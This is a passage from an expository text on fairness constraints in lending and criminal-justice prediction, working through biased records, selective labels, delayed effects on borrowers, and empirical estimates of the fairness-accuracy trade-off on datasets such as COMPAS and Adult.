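Repairing a rule need not wait until new borrowers repay or default. If 44% of a group now pass the check, its base rate must be (0.44 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. Asiaee and Aryan use estimates of this kind to correct the scores and choose new cutoffs. They tested the method on the income data, resampled so that only the base rates changed:

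| New base rates | Accuracy, old rule | Selection gap, old rule | Accuracy, updated for parity | Selection gap, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.855 | 0.149 | 0.850 | 0.004 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.846 | 0.189 | 0.821 | 0.013 |

Enforcing parity lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points when the groups' base rates differed by 5 points, and by 2.5 points when they differed by 25. These drops don't exactly measure the loss from fairness, because the old rule was no longer the best unconstrained rule. In a separate simulation, most of the improvement in parity came from resetting the cutoffs. This alone reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.023, and also correcting the scores reduced it to 0.020. However, the gap in error rates grew from 0.03 to about 0.15.

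All of this assumes that the evidence stays equally informative. If the mix of applicants changes instead, equal opportunity is no safer than parity. Suppose the lender in the running example equalizes the TPR at 0.678, and then 50 more people with a score of 0.2 apply from B. If the lender keeps approving the same 27.8 repayers, B's TPR falls to 0.55.

Chen and colleagues checked which kind of shift occurs in 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018, with income above $50,000 as the outcome. Within a state, the outcome shifted much more over time than the other variables, which is roughly the case where a rule that satisfies equalized odds continues to satisfy it. Between states in the same year, the characteristics of the population shifted far more than the outcome. A lender would therefore have less reason to expect equal error rates to last if it moved its rule to another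 state than if it kept using the rule in the same state.

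## Can a fairness constraint cost nothing, or even pay?

Every loss calculated so far assumes that the lender's records show correctly who repaid and that its decisions do not affect how many people will repay later. If the records understate repayment in group B, a lender that trusts them turns away applicants there who would repay, so a fairness constraint can raise its earnings. If loans change people's finances or incentives, a constraint can close the base-rate gap or help keep it open.

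### A gap that exists only in the records

Suppose B's applicants actually have the same scores as A's: 50 have a score of 0.8, 30 have 0.5 and 20 have 0.2, so 59% of each group repay. However, the company that collects payments mistakenly records a random 30% of B's repayments as defaults. A lender that estimates scores from these records will give B's applicants 0.56, 0.35 and 0.14. The recorded base rates are 0.59 and 0.41, as in the running example, but here the gap comes entirely from errors in the data.

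All the recorded scores in B are below the break-even score of 0.6, so without a constraint the lender makes no loans in B. It earns 25 from A and nothing from B, although it could earn 25 from each group.

Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of recorded repayers in both groups. The errors remove 30% of B's repayers from the records at every score, so the best applicants still account for 68% of recorded repayers in B, as they do in A. To keep lending to A's best applicants, the lender has to lend to B's best applicants too. It expects to lose 0.1 on each of those 50 loans but earns 0.5.

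| Rule chosen from the records | Loans in A | Loans in B | Expected earnings | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal opportunity or demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Equalized odds | 55.4 | 50 | 12 | 42 |

The fairness loss of equal opportunity calculated from these records is 5, but the constraint actually earns the lender an extra 25. Equalized odds does less well because the errors make some of B's repayers look like defaulters. Approving B's best applicants therefore seems to give B a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.37, compared with 0.24 in A. To match that rate in A, the lender has to make worse decisions there and approve about five more defaulters.

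However, a recorded gap may be real. If B's applicants truly had scores of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.14, the same records would be accurate, and equal opportunity would reduce the lender's earnings from 25 to 20. The lender cannot distinguish the two cases using its records alone, so it needs outside evidence about how those records were produced.

### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show when a fairness constraint fully corrects such errors. They measure utility by accuracy and assume that the most accurate rule selects the same share of each group. In both groups, the true outcome differs from this rule's prediction at random with probability η < 1/2, so the true base rates are equal.

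The data on B, a share r of the population, have two kinds of flaw. Only a fraction β₊ of B's successes and a fraction β₋ of its failures appear in the data at all, and a fraction ν of the successes that do appear have the wrong label. Equal opportunity, applied to the flawed data, recovers the best rule for the true outcomes if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

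The proof has four steps.

1. The flaws affect B's successes at random, so they do not change the true positive rate (TPR) of any rule. The best rule has equal TPRs in the true data and therefore also in the flawed data.
2. Take any other rule that satisfies equal opportunity. If it wrongly selects some people in a group and wrongly rejects others, the decision-maker can undo both kinds of mistake together, keeping the TPR fixed and reducing the recorded errors. What remains is a rule that only selects too many people or only too few, to the same extent in both groups.
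3. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with the size of this deviation, so the minimum is at one end: the best rule, selecting everyone or selecting no one.
4. The first inequality makes the best rule better than selecting no one, and the second makes it better than selecting everyone.

Both inequalities are easier to satisfy when B is small, because most of the data then come from A and are accurate. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both hold no matter how severe the flaws are. Group size also matters in the lending example. When the groups are the same size, equal opportunity stops working if the records miss more than half of B's repayments, because lending to the best applicants in both groups then looks unprofitable overall. If B makes up less than a quarter of applicants, equal opportunity works at any error rate.

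Equalized odds also recovers the best rule when successes are missing from the data, but not when they are mislabeled. Demographic parity may not recover it when successes are missing. Suppose half of each group succeeds, the features predict this perfectly, and half of B's successes are missing. A rule that selects only the successes then selects half of A but a third of B's remaining records. To reach parity in this data, the decision-maker also selects a quarter of B's failures, and so selects 62.5% of B in the real population.

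In Blum and Stangl's model, the best rule still satisfies demographic parity when successes are mislabeled, because the rule selects the same share of each group and mislabeling removes nobody from the data. Their claim that demographic parity has similar limitations in this case therefore does not follow from the model.

Another remedy is to give B's recorded successes more weight until B's base rate matches A's. This works for either flaw alone but can fail when they occur together. Suppose a quarter of B succeeds, but half of these successes are recorded as failures, and two thirds of those who fail are missing from the data. Recorded successes still make up a quarter of B's remaining records, the same as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half the people the best rule would select are recorded as failures.

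Exact recovery depends on every applicant being well above or well below the break-even score. If the lender's applicants had scores spread continuously and the records missed 30% of B's repayments, equal opportunity would lead to a cutoff of 0.71 on the true score in both groups. The correct cutoff is 0.60. Without the constraint, the lender would use that cutoff in A but would in effect use 0.86 in B. The constraint would correct more than half of the error in B but would also make the lender refuse some profitable applicants in A. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, but only where the best rule is both fair and robust.

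The errors must also be random among B's successes. As Cooper and Abrams (2021) note in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, equal opportunity relies on recorded outcomes. If past lenders marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, they don't count as repayers in the TPR. Suppose the records in the lending example missed the same number of B's repayments, but only among applicants with a true score of 0.8. These applicants would appear to have a score of 0.45, below those with a true score of 0.5. Under equal opportunity, the lender would approve all 30 of B's applicants at 0.5 but only 29 of the 50 at 0.8, and would earn 32 instead of 50.

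The strongest of these assumptions is that the groups have equal true base rates. Blum and Stangl admit that this is not always realistic, but they cite evidence that for some crimes, groups offend at similar rates while police arrest them at very different rates.

### Simulations with known true outcomes

Real datasets rarely include both the true outcomes and the flawed labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated data for *Unlocking Fairness*. They made success independent of group membership and then gave some people the wrong label. They trained ordinary classifiers and several fair ones on the flawed labels, and measured fairness by demographic parity.

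The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse when tested against the flawed labels, as most studies find. They did better against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the number of wrong labels. Fairness does not guarantee this improvement, since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies demographic parity.

Wick and colleagues also tested the case in which the gap in base rates is real. They treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data as true, which left the base rates unequal, and then added wrong labels. Measured against the true outcomes, the fair classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary one when few labels were wrong, but more accurate when enough were. A constraint can thus raise accuracy even if part of the recorded gap is real, provided the false part is large enough.

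In another experiment, they removed some of the protected group's successes from the training data. Two methods that enforced parity on these data overcompensated and favoured the protected group, as in Blum and Stangl's example with missing successes. A third method avoided this by equalizing selection rates in unlabelled data, from which nobody was missing. A lender could do the same by measuring selection rates among all its applicants instead of only those in its repayment records.

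### Outcomes seen only for people who were selected

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lends to, a problem known as selective labels. This can create a false gap between groups in two ways. Suppose again that both groups have group A's mix of applicants.

- Past loan officers approved 50 of the best applicants in A and 20 in B. If the lender counts everyone they refused as a failure, it records base rates of 0.40 and 0.16.
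- Past loan officers approved everyone with a score of at least 0.5 in B but only those with 0.8 in A. If the lender counts only the people who got loans, it records base rates of 0.80 in A and 0.69 in B.

Selective labels can also hide a real gap in base rates. In the running example, the two groups' base rates are 0.59 and 0.41, but 80% of approved applicants in each group repay.

Without further assumptions, the lender cannot tell from its records which group has the higher base rate. In A, 40 of the 50 borrowers repay, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.40, if none of the applicants the lender refused would have repaid, to 0.90, if all of them would have. In B, it could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.96.

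Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what a regulator can still learn about the frontier from such data. They use a version of Liang and colleagues' frontier, measuring accuracy separately for each group and unfairness as the difference in selection rates. Even with no assumptions about how past decision-makers chose people, a regulator can sometimes show that an existing rule is not on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. In that case, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair for every possible set of missing outcomes. This matters in American employment law, where a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

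Estimating the frontier itself requires stronger assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those selected must be as likely to succeed as those rejected, and everyone must have had some chance of selection. The method then gives more weight to selected people who had a low chance of selection. If a lender had approved a random tenth of applicants at some score, each approved applicant would count ten times. The lender in the running example fails the second condition because it never lends below 0.6.

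A lender that makes no loans in B never gets the repayment data that could show its scores there are wrong. A constraint that requires it to lend in B also produces that data.

### Accuracy in an ideal world

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) consider a different flaw in the available data, which are less informative about the disadvantaged group. They assume that the recorded outcomes are true and that half of each group succeeds.

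In one example, exam scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so the exam separates the disadvantaged group less well. The most accurate cutoffs are 2 and 2.5, with error rates of 2.3% and 6.7%. If the decision-maker keeps the privileged group's cutoff at 2, equal opportunity requires the same cutoff for the disadvantaged group, which raises that group's error rate to 9.1%.

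In ideal data, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would also average 0. The cutoff of 2 would then be the most accurate one for that group, with an error rate of 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist in their setting, so the rule that looked inaccurate on the given data is both fair and optimal on the ideal data. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

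The theorem shows that someone can construct data for which the fair rule is best, but not that these data describe any real population. Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal distributions are not unique. A decision-maker who has only the existing exam still has a 9.1% error rate under the constraint. In the lending example with false records, by contrast, the lender actually received the extra money.

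Their advice on collecting data is more directly useful. They prove that a new feature makes a group easier to classify exactly when it adds information about the outcome that the existing features don't provide. In their example, adding a second test, on which qualified people average one point more than unqualified people, would reduce the disadvantaged group's error rate under the constraint from 9.1% to 7.3%.

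Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to construct ideal data in practice. In their ideal world, race or sex has no causal effect on the outcome, so base rates are equal and the main fairness criteria can hold together. They altered records of 83,808 mortgage applications in Wisconsin from 2022 to approximate this world. Models that came closer to demographic parity ranked applicants less accurately on the original data but more accurately on the altered data.

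That improvement comes largely from the method, because removing the racial difference from the test data favours models that don't produce such a difference. The outcome was also whether a lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so the recorded base rates, 67.9% for white applicants and 48.6% for Black applicants, are past approval rates. The gap between them could reflect differences in ability to repay, discrimination or both, and altering the data does not show which.

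### When loans change the borrowers

The rest of this section assumes that the records are correct but lets decisions change base rates. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model the effect of loans on credit scores. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default, while people who do not get a loan keep their score.

Their outcome curve plots the average change in a group's credit scores against its selection rate. The curve rises at first because a lender starts with the applicants most likely to repay. It falls once the lender reaches people whose expected loss from default exceeds their expected gain from repayment. Eventually it drops below zero, and the group is worse off than if nobody had received a loan.

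Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150, the values Liu and colleagues use in their simulation. In group B of the running example, where the true base rate is 0.41, a loan to someone with a 0.8 probability of repaying raises their score by 30 points on average, while a loan to someone with a 0.5 probability lowers it by 37.5. The average change across all of group B peaks at a gain of 6 points when the selection rate is 20%, and falls to zero at 36%. Demographic parity requires a selection rate of 50%, which lowers the group's average score.

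The next table varies the number of points that a default removes and gives the average change for everyone in B.

| Points lost on default | Unconstrained | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +10.0 | +12.9 | +13.8 |
| 100 | +8.0 | +5.1 | +4.3 |
| 130 | +6.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| 150 | +6.0 | −2.8 | −5.3 |

Both constraints can thus lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Even when B improves, it can gain less than it would have without the constraint, as in the second row. Liu and colleagues prove that the unconstrained rule never causes a decline if every loan that is profitable for the lender also helps the borrower on average. They consider this condition realistic because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest.

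Liu and colleagues tested the model on the same 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average credit score of the Black group, while equal opportunity and the unconstrained rule did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered it. At the higher default cost, the bank also lends less to white applicants, so parity requires fewer risky loans to Black applicants. The Black group made up only 18% of the simulated population, which also favours closing the gap by lending more to Black applicants instead of less to white applicants.

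Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. It did so in an earlier example, where half the first group had a score of 0.8 and half 0.5, while half the second group had 0.8 and half 0.2. If 60% of the first group had 0.8 instead, the second group would receive fewer loans before the constraint but still have the higher TPR, so the lender would have to refuse about six of the second group's 50 best applicants to meet the constraint.

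If a loan is worth the same to everyone, the constraint has harmed the group that was already worse off, even without any delayed effect. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021) trace such cases to a mismatch between what a regulator equalizes and what people value. They prove that a constraint helps the disadvantaged group whenever the same group is disadvantaged by both measures. That condition fails in this example because the first group has the lower TPR and the second has fewer loans.

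Measurement error makes the constraints look more harmful than they are. Liu and colleagues show that a lender who underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores lends that group too little without a constraint, which leaves more room for the constraint to help. In the earlier example with false records, an analyst who trusted the data would predict that equal opportunity lowers B's average credit score by 12 points, when it would raise it by 15.

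Liu and colleagues suggest that, with a reliable model of these effects, a lender could instead maximize the group's average gain subject to a limit on lost profit. If a default removed 50 points, the lender could end up making the same loans in B as under demographic parity. If it removed 150, the lender would do best for B by lending no more than under its unconstrained rule.

The lender can also benefit later from loans that lose money now. Suppose applicants in B with a score of 0.5 take a first loan, and by their next application their score has risen to 0.8 if they repaid or fallen to 0.2 if they defaulted. Under demographic parity, the lender loses 7.5 on 30 such loans. In the next round, it can recover the loss by lending to the 15 who repaid, which earns 7.5. A lender that planned ahead would make these loans even without the constraint, unless it expected good borrowers to take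 their improved records to a competitor. In that case, requiring parity from every lender could benefit lenders as a whole.

### When people respond to the standard

Lending standards can also change what people do before they apply. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to acquire a skill and employers who see only the result of an imperfect test for it. If employers expect few people in a group to have the skill, they set a strict standard, which can make acquiring the skill less worthwhile. Two groups with equal ability can then have different base rates, and the employers' expectations about both will be correct.

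In a lending version, applicants who prepare for a loan, for instance by learning bookkeeping, will repay, and the others will default. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant. In each group, preparing costs 0.4 for 41% of people, 0.65 for 18% and 0.9 for the remaining 41%. Half of those who prepare pass the lender's check, and the other half get an unclear result. Of those who don't prepare, a quarter get an unclear result and the rest fail. As before, the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1.5 on a default.

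If the lender expects 59% of group A to prepare, it does best to approve everyone who doesn't fail. Preparing then raises a person's chance of a loan from 25% to 100%, and this benefit of 0.75 exceeds the cost for exactly 59% of people. If the lender expects 41% of group B to prepare, only 58% of people in B with unclear results will repay, so it does best to refuse them. Preparing then raises a person's chance of a loan from 0 to 50%, which is worthwhile for exactly 41% of people. The groups do prepare at different rates, but this difference persists only because the lender expects it.

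Coate and Loury then require employers to select both groups at the same rate. In the lending version, if B makes up a tenth of all applicants, this requirement can lead to two outcomes. In both, 59% of A's members prepare and 69% receive loans.

| Per 100 applicants in B | People who prepare | Loans | Lender's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 41 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Parity with equal investment | 59 | 69.3 | 43.6 |
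| Parity with a patronizing equilibrium | 41 | 69.3 | −1.4 |

In the first outcome, the lender applies A's standard to B, and B's applicants respond by preparing as often as A's. The gap disappears and the lender earns more than twice as much from B, so it has no reason to return to the old standard even if the constraint ends.

In the second equilibrium, the lender still expects only 41% of B to prepare. To match A's selection rate, it approves everyone in B who passes or gets an unclear result, and 31% of those who fail. People in B who do not prepare now have a 48% chance of a loan, so preparing is worth only 0.52. People whose cost of preparing is 0.65 therefore don't prepare, and the lender's expectation remains correct. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

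Whether this trap exists depends partly on group size. Lowering both selection rates by one percentage point would save the lender 1.5 on one bad loan in B, but the lender would also refuse nine profitable applicants in A, at a cost of 3.2. If the groups were the same size, the lender would refuse only one applicant in A, so it would lower the rates until it no longer had to approve anyone in B who failed. Preparing would again be worth 0.75 in B, and B's applicants would prepare as often as A's.

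The effect of a constraint can also depend on where and for how long it applies. Liu and colleagues cite a later model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to equality in the permanent one.

The choice of constraint matters too. The benefit of preparing is the value of a loan multiplied by TPR − FPR. Demographic parity allows this difference to be 0.75 in A and 0.52 in B. Equalized odds makes it the same in both groups, so groups with the same costs will prepare at the same rate and the patronizing equilibrium cannot occur. But both groups could settle at a preparation rate of 41%, where the lender earns 20.5 per 100 applicants from each group instead of 43.6.

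## How large is the loss in real data?

In the examples so far, a fairness constraint has cost the lender between none and all of its earnings. Estimates from real data also vary widely. An early study of defendants in one American county found that equal detention rates would raise violent crime by 9%. Later work on records from the same county found that accuracy fell by a few percentage points, and in one case by less than half a point. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured and which rules it compared.

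### Violent crime in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's Broward County records on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, rather than using COMPAS scores. The model used everything in the records except race. They imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. For each fairness constraint, they looked for the cutoffs that would prevent as much violent crime as possible, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

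| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who would otherwise go free |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The third constraint reduces utility the least because it allows groups to have different detention rates when prior convictions account for the difference. The size of the loss depends on which facts count as legitimate reasons for detention. If every recorded fact counted, the constraint would have no effect.

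The 17% follows almost directly from the gap in detention rates. Without a constraint, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, which averages to 30% if about 55% of defendants are Black. To detain 30% of each group, it has to release another 10% of Black defendants and detain another 12% of white defendants. Each change affects about 5.5% of all defendants, equal to 18% of the number detained. The effect on crime depends on the difference in risk between the people released and the people detained in their place.

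The court can also detain only a fixed number of people, so each low-risk person it detains takes the place of someone at higher risk. That can increase the utility lost to parity, as it did for the lender with capital for only 70 loans.

Newer studies of the Broward data measure how accurately a rule predicts any reoffending, so they don't test the 9% estimate. The estimate also relies on arrest data, which is an imperfect measure of crime.

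### The same loss in different units

The same loss can look large by one measure and small by another. A 9% rise in violent crime, for example, can correspond to a small change in accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of released defendants commit a violent crime when there is no constraint. With 70 of every 100 defendants released, 7 commit a violent crime, and a 9% increase adds 0.63 offenders. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court also detains 0.63 more people who would not have committed a violent crime. Accuracy therefore falls by 1.26 percentage points. In the lending example, demographic parity reduced the lender's earnings by 21% without reducing accuracy.

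Benger and Ligett found an even smaller loss of accuracy under a different constraint, sufficiency. They used the COMPAS scores themselves, with any reoffending within two years as the outcome, and compared white defendants with all others. The best unconstrained rule is right 68.1% of the time and the best rule that satisfies sufficiency 67.7%, or four fewer correct predictions per 1,000. The fair rule labels white defendants high-risk at scores of 7 or higher and everyone else at 6 or higher.

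The loss is small partly because COMPAS scores already come close to satisfying sufficiency. Benger and Ligett also assumed that a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, since they converted all scores to probabilities with a single curve, estimated from a fifth of the data. Under sufficiency the groups' selection rates remain different, so the loss could be small under sufficiency but large under parity.

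### Base-rate gaps and unequal predictability

Matsui Smola and Smola applied the same method to three datasets: the Adult census data on income, the COMPAS data, and newer income data from California. For each, they calculated how much predictive signal (TPR − FPR) remains under exact equalized odds. The last column below gives the remaining selection gap, which is the base-rate gap multiplied by this TPR − FPR.

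| Data and groups | Base-rate gap | Best signal in the easier group | Best signal in the harder group | Selection gap under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.199 | 0.730 | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.369 | 0.306 | 0.040 |
| California, white and non-white residents | 0.086 | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.055 |

Since only the signal of the harder-to-predict group survives, the easier group loses 13% of its signal in the Adult data, 17% in COMPAS and 1% in California. The size of the base-rate gap does not explain this order, because COMPAS has a smaller gap than Adult but a larger relative loss. Matsui Smola and Smola concluded that the ratio of the two signals measures how much the groups differ in predictability. They had expected it to measure the loss from equalized odds.

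Signal also differs from earnings. The rule with the highest signal in a group selects everyone whose score exceeds that group's base rate, so it earns the most only when the decision-maker's break-even score equals that base rate. These figures could be too high or too low for a lender with a break-even score of 0.6.

### When the comparison is not between two best rules

The difference between a fair rule and an ordinary one measures the loss from fairness only if each rule is the best of its kind. Wilms and Heitz show how the comparison can go wrong otherwise. They trained a simple model on 5,000 people from the Adult data, without the protected attribute, then tried 10,000 pairs of cutoffs, one for each group, on another 40,222 people. They compared the resulting frontier with rules from PF-SMG, a training method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente that optimizes for both accuracy and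 equal selection rates.

The group cutoffs did clearly better, even where no fairness was required. In that case, both methods should select everyone with a score above 0.5, regardless of group. PF-SMG only approximated this cutoff, selecting some people below 0.5 and rejecting some above it. Anyone who compared PF-SMG's fair rules with the best ordinary rule would attribute the loss from these avoidable mistakes to fairness.

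A broader comparison has a similar problem. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used a standard tool that sets a separate cutoff for each group, and tested it on eight prediction tasks from seven data sources. Where Narla measured accuracy, demographic parity lowered it by about zero to 0.159.

A simple upper bound helps check such figures. If the highest and lowest selection rates under the ordinary rule differ by g, a decision-maker can move every group to the median rate by changing at most g/2 of all decisions. Each change turns at most one correct decision into a wrong one, so exact parity need not reduce accuracy by more than g/2.

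| Data and model | Selection gap before | Most that parity needs to cost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students, gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Law students, logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.165 | 0.148 |
| Law students, random forest | 0.336 | 0.168 | 0.010 |
| Health survey, three models | 0.069 to 0.092 | 0.035 to 0.046 | 0.071 to 0.133 |
| School pupils, gradient boosting | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.076 |

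In the health survey, the models lost more accuracy than parity could require. One reason, according to Narla, is that the tool maximized balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases that the rule rejects. The ordinary models used the usual cutoff of 0.5, which suits a decision-maker who cares about accuracy. Maximizing balanced accuracy shifts the break-even score from 0.5 to the base rate of the whole population. The reported losses therefore include both the effect of this shift and the effect of the constraint. To separate the two, Narla would have needed an unconstrained rule that also maximized balanced accuracy.

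The law-school results suggest that parity by itself may reduce accuracy only slightly. All three models closed at least 96% of the selection gap, but the random forest lost only one percentage point of accuracy in doing so.

On COMPAS and on national income data, no model lost more than 0.035 in accuracy, but these models did not reach parity. Among racial groups with at least 30 people in the COMPAS test data, logistic regression reduced the gap only from 0.385 to 0.187. Since the first steps towards parity usually reduce accuracy the least, closing the remaining half of the gap would probably reduce it more. One COMPAS model became slightly more accurate under the constraint. A true fairness loss cannot be negative, so either the unconstrained model was not the best available or the improvement was due to chance.

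### Losses measured in money

Accuracy is a poor measure of what a bank loses, so *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compares fairness methods on seven real credit datasets by both the profitability and the predictive performance of the resulting scores. It also checks each method against several fairness criteria, including ones the method was not designed to meet.

Narla's more recent results for Lending Club, an American consumer lender, show why profit should be considered separately. About 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. Before the intervention, one model predicted default for fewer than 4% of all borrowers. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, so at least half of the people it flagged must have repaid.

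The switch to balanced accuracy can explain this increase, because with a default rate of 20%, it leads the tool to flag roughly everyone whose chance of default exceeds 20%. Parity cannot explain it, because the selection rates of the income groups differed by only 2.4 percentage points to begin with.

Whether that is expensive depends on how much the lender loses on a default. In the running example, a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender should refuse only applicants whose chance of default exceeds 40%. It would give up many profitable loans by using the tool's cutoff. If a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, the lender would want a 20% cutoff even without a fairness constraint, and the intervention could raise its profit.

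### Approximate fairness

Most estimates of a small loss allow some unfairness to remain. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorem matters less in practice than researchers had believed. They show that a large set of models can approximately satisfy combinations of fairness criteria that cannot hold exactly.

Newer work supports part of this conclusion but questions the argument for it. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that Bell and colleagues assume a classifier exists for any assignment of labels to the test data. A real lender can choose only among rules that use the information it has. The argument also requires adjusting features of the population, which a lender usually cannot control.

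Jiang and Dobriban start from what a given model can do. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve.
2. Among the points on or below the curves, find those that lose the least accuracy while keeping every disparity within its limit. Limits on selection and error rates are linear, so a standard optimization program can handle them. Positive predictive value is a ratio, so the method fixes a target for it, solves the problem, and repeats this for other targets.
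3. Mix cutoffs at random within each group to obtain the chosen rates.

On COMPAS and American income data, this approach approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal positive predictive values together. The loss of accuracy was close to the minimum possible, though that minimum can be large when the fairness constraints are strict.

Matsui Smola and Smola's limit on signal, which is total unfairness divided by the base-rate gap, helps show when approximate fairness is easy. Suppose a regulator allows five percentage points each for the selection gap and the larger error-rate gap, or 0.10 in total. In the California data, this tolerance doesn't limit signal, since 0.10 is more than the base-rate gap. In COMPAS, the limit is 0.76, about twice the highest signal any cutoff achieves. In the Adult data, it is 0.50, well below the 0.633 available in the harder group. The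 same tolerance therefore forces a loss of signal in the Adult data, though it may cause little loss in COMPAS or the California data.

### Scarce places in public programmes

The most encouraging evidence comes from programmes that cannot serve everyone. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied predictions used to allocate limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They found that reducing disparities between groups caused a negligible loss of accuracy.

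This result differs from the Broward estimate, which also assumes a fixed number of places, probably because of how scarce the places are. A programme that can help only a few people may find enough high-scoring candidates in every group, as the lender did when it had capital for 40 loans. A court that detains 30% of defendants has to include people with much lower scores.

Later work only partly supports this explanation. Goethals and colleagues also expect small losses when places are very scarce, but in Bachmat and Livni Navon's example of the gifted children, equal opportunity removed almost all the benefit of a small programme. Scarcity alone therefore does not guarantee a small loss, though the results of Rodolfa and colleagues are still good evidence about programmes like the ones they studied.

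### Estimating the frontier from limited data

All these studies estimate the frontier from a sample. The most direct approach, which Wilms and Heitz used on the Adult data, is to train a model, try many cutoffs on test data and keep the best combinations. This makes the frontier look slightly too good, because some combinations score best by luck. The effect should be small with 40,222 people, but many datasets are much smaller.

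Detecting a small loss takes a lot of data. If two rules disagree about 10% of people, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.1/n), or one percentage point when n is 1,000. A loss of 0.4 points, like the one Benger and Ligett calculated, would be two standard errors from zero only in a sample of about 25,000 people, several times the number of defendants in the COMPAS data.

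Matsui Smola and Smola ran into this limit. In theory, a rule that satisfies equalized odds has total unfairness equal to its signal times the base-rate gap. When they applied their rules to new data, the unfairness was 1.005 times this amount in California, with 195,665 people, and 1.87 times in COMPAS, with 5,278. The COMPAS result could still be due to chance, since their test would have accepted a ratio of about 2.4. They had also predicted that no other method would beat their estimated frontier on new data, but one did in California, so only the theoretical bound is a firm ceiling.

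Estimates of unfairness are less reliable when some groups are small. Narla measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least selected of six racial groups in COMPAS, but the test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. By this measure, the parity constraint made two of the three models less fair, but it made all three fairer when groups with fewer than 30 people were excluded.

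The data used to set the cutoffs also matter. The tool in Narla's study set them using the models' training records. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so the cutoffs worked badly for new people. Among school pupils, the gap between the sexes rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training records to choose the cutoffs, the gap fell to 0.007.

### Estimates from scores alone

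*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frontier using only each person's group and "soft label", without training a classifier or observing any outcomes. "Soft label" is the field's term for the probability that a person has the outcome, which is a correct score in the terms used here.

Without a constraint, the best rule's probability of a mistake about someone with score s is s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller. In the running example, 70 applicants have a score of 0.8, 60 have 0.5 and 70 have 0.2, so the expected number of mistakes is 14 + 30 + 14 = 58 out of 200. This gives the accuracy of 71% found earlier.

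A fairness constraint adds the problem of finding the cutoffs, which depend on the population. Sharma and colleagues divide the scores into two parts and proceed as follows:

1. Use the first part to estimate each group's share of the population. For demographic parity, the cutoffs are then 1/2 plus λ/(2 × share) in one group and 1/2 minus the corresponding amount in the other, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier.
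2. Use the second part to calculate the expected error and the selection gap under these cutoffs, which gives one point on the frontier.
3. Change λ and repeat, using a halving search like that of Zeng and colleagues to reach any required level of fairness.

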